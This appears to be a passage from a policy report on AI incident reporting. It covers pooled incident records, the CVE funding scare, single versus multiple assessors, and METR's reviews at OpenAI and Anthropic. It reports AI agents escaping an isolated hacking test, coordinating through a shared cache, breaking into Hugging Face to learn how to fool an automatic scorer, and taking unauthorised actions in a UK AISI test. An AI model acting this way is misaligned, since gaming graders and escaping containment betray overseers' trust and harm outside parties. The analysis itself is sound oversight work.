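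Near misses are too numerous and too vaguely defined for the same treatment. A developer that had to report each one within 72 hours would either send the shared body too many trivial reports or interpret "near miss" as narrowly as it could. Periodic summaries would be more useful. Developers would have immunity for anything they reported in good faith and would have to keep the underlying logs.

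Finally, the statute has to keep the recipient separate from the agencies that punish. The recipient can be a public body, as NASA is, but not the FTC or a task force that the FTC's chairman helps to lead. It should be able to pass on reports of a crime or an imminent danger, as NASA does with crimes and accidents, and the law should list those exceptions in advance so that developers can plan around them. A developer that suspects the recipient will decide case by case will have its lawyers write the report.

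## Pooling: what one shared incident record gains and risks

Pooling puts incident reports from different developers into one record, as a flood agency combines readings from many gauges. Anyone holding all four developers' reports of the incidents at Irregular could have seen at once that the companies shared a supplier.

Pooling incident reports is a natural monopoly, because setting up a record costs far more than adding an entry to it. But keeping one record instead of several saves little money. The more important considerations are how much sooner a combined record reveals a fault and what would happen if somebody stole it.

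### What a second record would cost

A shared record needs software, an agreed format and staff to check the entries. The CVE list of software flaws is the best guide to what that would cost. According to The Record, the contract behind the list paid for a website and about a dozen analysts. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. That sum would cover less than four months of the agent reviews that OpenAI says cost more than $500,000 a day.

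A second AI incident record would duplicate the set-up costs without adding any incidents, so pooling meets the test for a natural monopoly. But the duplicated costs would be small compared with what developers already spend on detection.

Separate records also duplicate editorial work. Whenever a report arrives, an editor has to check whether it describes an incident already on file. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help the AI Incident Database do this by retrieving similar earlier incidents. If several organisations keep records, each has to make the check, and anyone who wants a total has to repeat it across all of them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had to merge duplicates from three public databases to count 9,001 distinct incidents.

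The cost test leaves out most of the benefit of pooling, because it treats a report as equally useful wherever it is filed. A report of a rare fault is much more useful when the same record contains two others like it.

### How much sooner a pool reveals a fault

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers' agents share a rare fault. It causes failures at random, at a constant average rate of 0.4 a year at each developer, and analysts need three cases to recognise the pattern. The average wait for the third case is three divided by the yearly rate, so analysts at a single developer would wait an average of 3/0.4 = 7.5 years. With a pooled record, they would see two cases a year and wait an average of 1.5 years.

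That comparison flatters the pool, because one of the five developers will probably be unlucky enough to have three failures well before 7.5 years are up. The chance that a developer has had fewer than three after *t* years is

S(t) = e^(−0.4t) · [1 + 0.4t + (0.4t)²/2]

The chance that all five have had fewer than three by time t is S(t)⁵. The average wait until the first of them reaches three is ∫S(t)⁵dt from zero to infinity, or about 3.3 years. The pool is still more than twice as fast. With pooling, everyone also learns of the pattern, whereas a developer that works it out alone may keep it quiet.

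| Arrangement | Average wait for the third case |
|---|---|
| One given developer, alone | 7.5 years |
| Whichever of the five gets there first, each alone | 3.3 years |
| Two records that exchange nothing, covering three developers and two: whichever gets there first | 2.0 years |
| One record, everything reported | 1.5 years |
| One record, with one developer reporting nothing | 1.9 years |
| One record, with half of all cases reported | 3.0 years |

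Most of the gain disappears if developers report only half their cases. The pool then takes three years to collect three cases, barely less time than the first developer to reach three alone, and it takes longer than that developer if reporting falls below about 45%. A developer that can read the record does somewhat better, because it can add the cases it kept to itself. It would see 0.4 cases a year of its own and 0.8 from the other four, and would reach three in 2.5 years. A record that developers can search is therefore more useful than one that only a government can read.

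Each new member shortens the pool's wait by less than the one before. A second developer cuts it from 7.5 years to 3.75, while a sixth would cut it only from 1.5 years to 1.25. The sixth developer gains far more than the existing members do, since its own wait drops from 7.5 years to 1.25. So large developers that already share with one another may see little point in admitting a small one, even though it has the most to learn.

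The calculation assumes that failure rates stay constant, but the use of agents is growing quickly. If each developer's rate starts at 0.4 a year and doubles every year, the expected number of cases reaches three after about 2.6 years at one developer and after one year in the pool. Pooling then shortens the wait by a factor of two and a half instead of five. Failures may also come in clusters, as they did at Irregular, in which case pooled records could reveal the common cause within weeks.

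The calculation also assumes that the failures are comparable and that analysts can recognise this. If only three of the five developers' agents have the fault, the wait is 2.5 years. If all five have it but analysts recognise only 70% of the reports as the same fault, the wait is 2.1 years, the same as if developers had withheld the other 30%. Unrelated failures that look alike also reach three cases five times as fast in the pool, so analysts will investigate more false patterns.

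Pooling reports is useful for faults that look like bad luck the first time. If a fault is obvious from a single case, the five developers would see the first case after an average of six months whether or not they pooled their reports, and the company concerned would only need to tell the others.

### What the existing records hold

Nobody has yet built a pool of developers' own reports. The existing records are public databases, drawn mostly from the news, and a large body of company filings.

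Editors at the AI Incident Database check submissions from the public and group them into incidents. The database had reached entry 1697 by late September 2026. Two of the five incidents then on its front page involved police officers who had used a network of licence-plate cameras to follow women. The others were an AI note-taker that added false drug use to a patient's medical record, an arrest over sexual deepfakes, and a knife attack planned with ChatGPT. Local news had reported one of the police cases in October 2022, almost four years before the database added it.

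The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a more automated service called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses a news feed that processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could have led to harm.

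| Record | Size in 2026 | Source of entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | About 1,700 incidents | Public submissions, checked by editors |
| OECD monitor | 7,027 incident entries | Software that groups news articles |
| AIAAIC, a smaller independent repository | About 1,500 incidents | Editors, mainly from news reports |
| US company filings | 2,367 passages that disclose an AI risk | Companies' statements to investors |

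The OECD and AIAAIC figures come from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). The OECD monitor's count is larger partly because it often lists the same event more than once. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the monitor for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The search returned 85 matches for 2024 and 2025, of which four individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

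The same researchers used OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT to estimate that American users had about 2.4 million conversations of this kind in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users raised suicide or self-harm grew from about 4 million to 12 million. If that is right, the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third, even though the number that went badly rose. The estimate extends one company's data to the whole industry, and the researchers put only a 59% chance on that pattern of growing use and falling risk. Even so, news reports evidently capture a tiny fraction of such cases. An incident record alone can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or just more widely used. For that, developers would have to report both how often their systems fail and how much people use them.

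News coverage favours incidents with a victim and a story. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that technical incidents in which nobody dies are the most likely to be missed, and most control incidents fit that description. The OECD is similarly cautious about its own data. Its study *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes changes in press coverage, and according to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

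The public entries also lack the detail needed to match one failure with another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The AI Incident Database recorded the cause as "distributional bias". An engineer at another company could not act on that label, and the developer keeps the logs that would explain the failure.

Company filings are an incomplete alternative to press reports. Firms listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that matter to the business, and can be liable for misleading them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

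The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general warning that AI agents may make errors counts as disclosure in this study, so even the 26% figure makes disclosure look better than it is. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any listed company except Alphabet.

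Other company figures are hard to compare. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the number of banned accounts a developer publishes partly reflects how much it spent on looking for abuse.

### Eight criteria tested on ten incidents

A pool is only useful if somebody notices when a group of entries adds up to something serious. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident calls for an international response, and worked through them on ten documented incidents. The criteria ask:

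1. whether AI helped cause the incident
2. whether a legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems
3. whether it is so dangerous that governments should act before anyone is hurt, as with the theft of a model's parameters, help with a biological weapon or a developer's loss of control
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them together
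5. what kind of harm it did, and how severe the harm was on a five-level scale
6. whether containing it needs several countries
7. whether it did permanent damage that affects other countries
8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-linked hackers' use of Claude for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in chatbots' training data |
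| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
| No action | An alleged poison plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting systems; a developer's alleged failure to warn police about a violent user |

The criteria worked well for single dramatic events such as the espionage campaign, but were harder to apply to the deepfakes and the psychological harm. Grok's users made about 6,700 sexual images an hour at the peak, and each image on its own might rate only level 2 or 3 on the severity scale. The case reached the escalation threshold because the fourth criterion let the assessors count the images together.

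Gomez and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 would miss many incidents of this sort because the laws assess each one separately. They give three other reasons. Most triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer can't see harm that happens outside its systems. Some thresholds are impractical to test, such as whether an incident infringed fundamental rights. And the laws cover events with a beginning and an end, so they miss a steady background of harm.

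Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to add together related computer failures that have the same root cause, instead of judging each one separately. An AI developer could do this for its own failures, but it would need a shared incident record to match them with another company's.

The study doesn't show how many incidents the present laws miss. The researchers chose the ten cases and judged them by their own criteria, and they accept that other assessors might reach different results. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm met the scale's written description of level 4 in any single category, yet the framework escalated both, so judgement clearly affected the results.

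A pool of developers' reports would also miss some incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues think that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed them. Nobody knew who was running the coding agent or which model it used, so nobody knew which developer to ask for a report.

### A common format

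Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring ongoing harm much as banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some losses every month and raises an alarm when they exceed a set level. An AI monitor would also need a baseline, which requires data from several developers in matching categories.

AI companies' incident categories don't match yet. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000. The two measures overlap, and OpenAI counts users while Anthropic counts conversations, so the figures can't be added together.

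A shared format fixes this at little cost and, once published, is a pure public good. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel present one for faults that outside researchers discover. It has fields for the system, the time, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policy it breaks. For faults in a model's output, they also ask how often the bad output appears. They propose a central office to pass each report to every company that may have the same fault.

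CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites American healthcare as a warning, because voluntary and uncoordinated reporting there missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It recommends that a single authority set minimum requirements, which agencies in different fields could adapt. The international standards bodies ETSI and ISO have also started work, which McGregor credits the OECD's reporting framework with prompting.

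McGregor also sees a limit to standardisation, because computer security specialists and people who work on other kinds of harm need different information, and forcing one group's form on the other slows adoption. A short set of common fields, with separate additions for security and other incidents, would avoid most of this problem. The common fields would need to include at least the date, the kind of system, the control that failed and the outcome, because analysts can't count three similar cases without them.

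### How the list of software flaws nearly stopped

The CVE list has been the common catalogue of software flaws since 1999. It gives each flaw a number, so that security scanners, software makers and hospital IT staff all identify it the same way. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the list under contract, and the US government has been the list's only funder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* calls the list a global public good and notes that neither its annual budget nor the status of its intellectual property is public.

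In April 2025, MITRE disclosed that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. For roughly a day, a catalogue that security products worldwide depend on seemed likely to shut down. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then extended the contract by 11 months, a day before it ran out. According to CPO Magazine, senior CISA official Nick Andersen later called the episode a “workflow issue” with the paperwork and denied that the government had ever meant to stop paying.

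Rivals appeared within days. Several members of the list's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the programme and remove its “single point of failure”, as Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) reports. They had been planning it for a year. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed its own identifiers, and a private firm, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply failed.

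CISA responded that leading the programme was its own job, and that private owners would have conflicts of interest. By January 2026 it had renegotiated the contract. The programme's funding appears to have moved from money left over in CISA's budget to a protected budget line, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The contract is still secret, and MITRE has refused to show it even to a board member who asked repeatedly.

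The immediate danger has passed, and the CVE list is still the standard. Congress has considered giving it a firmer legal basis, but officials warned that rigid rules could stop it adapting, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. The pressing problem now is the volume of new entries. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, driven by AI tools that find flaws. CISA published a plan that month to improve the quality of the entries. Experts quickly pointed to gaps in the plan, including the lack of published baseline figures, according to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*.

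Assigning CVE numbers to software vulnerabilities has proved easier to expand than analysing the vulnerabilities. NIST, which adds details to CVE entries in a separate database, has stopped doing so for most of them, according to Socket (2025). An AI incident record that accepted every near miss could also receive more reports than its operators could analyse.

For AI, the story supports a single list of identifiers. After the scare, organisations built back-ups and alternatives, but the EU's vulnerability database still relies on CVE numbers because a flaw is harder to deal with when it has three names. The story also shows that a contract can be a source of common-cause failure, as faulty software can, since competing companies' security products would all have suffered if one agency had missed one renewal. A shared AI record would need multi-year funding and a copy of its identifiers held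 elsewhere, whoever owns it.

### One database or several

The Institute for Security and Technology favors keeping a single international catalogue of software flaws and letting countries or regions build their own services on top of it. AI incident reporting could use the same structure, with one list of identifiers, one core format and several databases.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) gives two reasons for having more than one reporting system. First, the people who know about incidents are scattered. In the United States, for example, reports on pesticide poisoning come through farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government departments, and no single form would suit them all. Second, a system for learning from mistakes needs different rules from one for punishing them, so a body that uses one database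 for both may do neither well.

Distrust between countries also makes a single shared record less likely. CSO Online quotes a source close to the CVE programme who said that some Europeans don't want to send technical data to a US-funded body, even though that body will publish the flaws anyway. They would presumably be warier of sending it confidential reports about their own companies' agents. There will probably be several databases, whether or not one would be cheaper.

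Several databases can keep the statistical gain from pooling if they use a common format and exchange every new case. In the earlier example, it takes about two years to detect the fault with two separate records, but 1.5 years if they exchange cases this way, the same as with one record. This arrangement duplicates some staff and requires checking whether two entries describe the same incident.

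Security is where an AI record differs most from the CVE list. Published flaws are no use to a thief who can read them for free, but a store of confidential reports would contain descriptions of faults that nobody has yet fixed. Suppose that each store has a 2% chance a year of a successful break-in, and that the break-ins are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance in a year that something leaks | Chance in a year that everything leaks |
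|---|---|---|
| One central store | 2% | 2% |
| Five stores, one for each developer's reports | 9.6% | Almost nil |
| Five stores, each with a full copy | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Dividing the reports among five stores makes it more likely that some will leak and almost impossible that all will, while the average number stolen stays the same. Keeping full copies in five places is the worst arrangement for secrecy, because a breach of any one exposes everything. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, has suggested that South-East Asian countries mirror a vulnerability database so that it never goes offline. Mirroring is sensible for published flaws but dangerous for confidential ones.

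The table doesn't account for differences in attackers and defences, or for faults that AI systems share. A central store would attract more capable attackers than five small ones, though it could also afford better defences. Keeping the reports separate protects developers less than it seems to, because faults often carry over from one AI system to another, as Longpre and Appel point out. A thief who stole only one developer's reports might learn how to attack all five developers' systems.

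The safest course is to keep less in the shared record. Analysts can usually spot a pattern across cases without the full logs or the exact steps that let an agent break out. Developers could submit only the core fields and keep the rest on their own systems. When several entries looked alike, analysts would ask the companies concerned for more detail.

Shorter entries are harder to match. If analysts recognise only 70% of cases as a result, the wait in the example grows from 1.5 years to 2.1. That delay is reasonable when the shorter entries keep unfixed security flaws out of a central store. Shortening the entry makes little sense for an incident like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where the details would teach other developers a lot and barely help an attacker. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish sharing security flaws, which carries risks, from sharing safety hazards, which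 is critical to learning. For security flaws, developers could add the missing details once every affected company had fixed the problem.

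## Assessment: one assessor or several

The cost test favours a single assessor for the shared incident record, because a second would read the same files at about the same cost. But the sums are small. METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that its investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI says it spends more than that every day reviewing its agents' activity. The case for several assessors therefore depends mainly on how often a second one catches what the first misses.

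### The case for duplication, and a reply

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with a flight on which the rudder failed and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Engineers build spare capacity into airliners, and Landau thought public administration needed it too. If a part fails one time in 100, and a spare fails independently at the same rate, both fail only one time in 10,000.

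Duplication also exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post about defence budgeting, quotes Landau's warning that in an organisation with only the “absolutely minimal number of parts”, nobody could detect an error. Similarly, a lone assessor's mistake can go unnoticed because nobody has a different answer to compare it with.

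Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged this reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan argued that extra guards could make the plants less secure, for three reasons:

- Common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure, occurs when an added part brings in a fault that defeats the rest. A new guard might be working for the thieves.
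- Social shirking occurs when each guard pays less attention because others are also on watch.
- Overcompensation occurs when people feel safer and take bigger risks.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as managers added guards. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error.

Using two assessors instead of one could cause three problems. Every extra copy of the confidential reports adds to the risk of theft. Each assessor may assume that the other has checked the difficult cases. A developer with two favourable assessments may release a model that it would have held back with only one.

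Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a politician who decides how many agencies should do the same job when their aims may differ from the politician's. Duplication helps most when the politician can't trust any of the agencies. If one agency already wants what the politician wants, adding others helps less, and each may leave the work to the rest. By this reasoning, a second AI assessor is most valuable when the developer chose the first one and can dismiss it.

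### Misses and false alarms

Suppose that an assessor misses a real danger 20% of the time. Two independent assessors would both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Now suppose that half of each one's misses have a common cause, such as a log that the developer never supplied. Write m for the miss rate and β for the share of misses with a common cause. The chance that both miss the danger is about

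βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With these figures, the chance that both assessors miss is 0.1 + 0.1², or 11%. The second assessor nearly halves the misses, but a third would catch almost none of those that remain, because nearly all of them come from the common cause.

Each additional assessor adds false alarms. If two assessors each raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, independently of each other, at least one of them will raise one in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless cases.

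| Assessors | All miss a real danger, if independent | All miss it, if half of misses have a common cause | At least one raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 22.6% |

The rule for handling disagreement between assessors matters as much as the number of assessors. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a year and ten describe a real danger. One assessor would catch eight and raise about 50 false alarms. With two assessors whose misses partly overlap, a shared body that acted on an alarm from either would catch about nine dangers and face 97 false alarms. If it acted only when both agreed, it would face two or three false alarms but catch only about seven dangers. One assessor's alarm should be enough to justify phoning the developer. Anything more disruptive, such as asking several companies to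 switch off their agents, should usually require alarms from both.

Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second assessor. If a careful assessor misses 20% of dangers and half of misses still have a common cause, two assessors do worse than one careful assessor once each of them misses more than about 34%. Effort would have to drop a lot for that to happen, but it could if both are overworked and each knows that the other will look.

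### Weather centres and famine warnings

Weather forecasting is the best-measured case of using several assessors. *Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts Using an Ensemble of Dynamical Models* (Goerss, 2000) found that averaging the hurricane tracks forecast by three models reduced the error to about a fifth below that of the best single model.

Adding more centres doesn't always help, though. In *Comparing TIGGE multi-model forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012) combined temperature forecasts from nine centres and found the result no better than the best single system, that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Combining only the four best centres did beat the European system. But once the researchers corrected the European forecasts for their known past errors, they matched or beat the four-centre combination.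 Some of the money for a second assessor might therefore be better spent on checking the first one's record.

Comparing forecasts is useful even without averaging them. In October 2012, the European model showed Hurricane Sandy turning towards the north-eastern United States about a week before it came ashore. For several more days, the main American model still showed the storm staying out at sea. Forecasters who could see both had reason to take the threat seriously earlier than they would have with the American model alone.

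Famine warning has more than one assessor, so it continued when one of them went offline. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, covered about 30 countries. It went offline at the end of January 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and stayed offline for months. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and governments that rates hunger on a five-phase scale, kept working. In May 2025 it projected that about 470,000 people in Gaza would face the worst phase, and in August it confirmed a famine there.

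Before the shutdown, the two systems had also checked each other. In mid-2024, FEWS NET concluded that northern Gaza had probably passed the threshold for famine, but the IPC's review committee found the evidence too weak. Two months later, the committee agreed with FEWS NET that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan. Each system was also exposed to pressure from a different government. FEWS NET withdrew a warning about Gaza in December 2024 after its American funders objected. Sudan's government pulled out of the IPC the same month, just before the IPC reported that famine had spread.

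The back-up, the IPC, had relied partly on FEWS NET's analysts and its data on rainfall and food prices, so losing FEWS NET weakened the IPC too. Nobody has measured how many crises the IPC missed or recognised late as a result.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Several groups have assessed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI investigated it and had the security firm CrowdStrike check the main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. METR took no payment apart from computing credits.

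The team received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents during a hacking test. METR reported that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software cache, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, in line with OpenAI's first report. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters to other developers because securing the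 answers would not stop agents from trying to trick a scorer.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR could look at events up to 13 July, but not at the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, the company's safeguards or its plans to fix them. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out what this selection might miss, and OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much fuller set. On the last visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. They would have unknowingly published a poorer account if they had stopped after the first visit.

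The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers had been running. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reviewed a case in which an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, but its summary didn't make the deception clear. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but doubted that it would have noticed. A second assessor that gave the same transcripts to the same model would probably repeat some of these mistakes.

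METR also acknowledged its concern that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It said this concern influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Inviting a second assessor can help even before that assessor has read anything. Anthropic's first search for breakouts covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering files to share with METR in August, the company came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

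METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and includes a review of the assessment, written by the company's own model, Claude. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

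In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report.

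METR had more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The section of Anthropic's report that it reviewed covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had challenged the company before, when it reviewed the February edition in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

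| METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Not compared here | The report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
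| Automated research, August report | The internal report and extensive non-public data | Could redact | Risk low, but the early warning threshold may have been crossed |

In these reviews, a second assessor did what Landau hoped. Given the same evidence, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning even where it accepted the conclusion. But readers often can't judge who is right. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study by METR, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a third opinion would be most useful there, but the redactions also make it hardest to get.

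### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside assessor depends on employees to explain which records exist and what they mean. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it.

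OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the breach. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company denied the firings had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their joint letter, the three deny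 leaking concerns about a new model to the press and say Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even a person whose job is to talk to auditors. But the three also fear that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. If staff do become cautious, a second or third assessor won't help much, because they will all be interviewing the same people. Written rules on what employees may tell an assessor would protect both sides better than a manager's judgement afterwards.

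### The auditors promised under the Accord

The White House Accord calls for the auditors or evaluators to be independent and external, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire theirs by the end of the month.

Anthropic was early to bring in outside evaluators, giving six METR employees desks, company computers and access to internal tools in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, although *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can still require some redactions. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

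Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic is some evidence against the charge of bias, but it doesn't address the objections about staffing and authority, which would apply even to an impartial evaluator.

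The Accord could add many auditors but provide few second opinions. If each of the six companies hires its own auditor, nobody will check the auditors' work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Having each evaluator cover a different subject is useful, but it doesn't reduce the 20% miss rate in the example.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's pilot study of misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Studying all four lets METR compare them in a way that separate auditors couldn't, but any blind spot in its methods would affect its view of every company. Having one assessor look across the companies and another check a sample of its judgements would address both weaknesses.

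The best example so far of two assessors examining the same case is the UK AI Security Institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, in which nine of 43 runs led to unauthorised actions outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report on the institute's website. The institute had run the test and kept the records, so Anthropic couldn't decide what the institute saw.

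### Why crash investigators are separate from regulators

The US National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. A 1974 law made it fully independent. Investigators sometimes have to conclude that a regulator's rules were bad or that it failed to enforce them, and an agency has an obvious reason to avoid that conclusion about itself.

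The DC-10 airliner shows how the two jobs can conflict. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA let the manufacturer make them voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 a cargo door blew off another DC-10, near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The board, an independent assessor, had found the danger but could only recommend a remedy, and it still cannot order one today.

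A more recent case shows the value of a second assessor. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the National Transportation Safety Board had searched existing flight data and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport were within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to the same data and could have run this search before the accident.

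An AI regulator could face the same conflict. If CAISSI, the government's AI standards centre, tested a model before release and later investigated an incident the model had caused, it would have to judge whether its own test was good enough.

The board relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline to help examine the wreckage, but it decides what to examine, takes charge of the flight recorders and can issue subpoenas. METR had none of these powers at OpenAI. An AI investigator could use company engineers in the same way, provided it chose the dates and the data itself.

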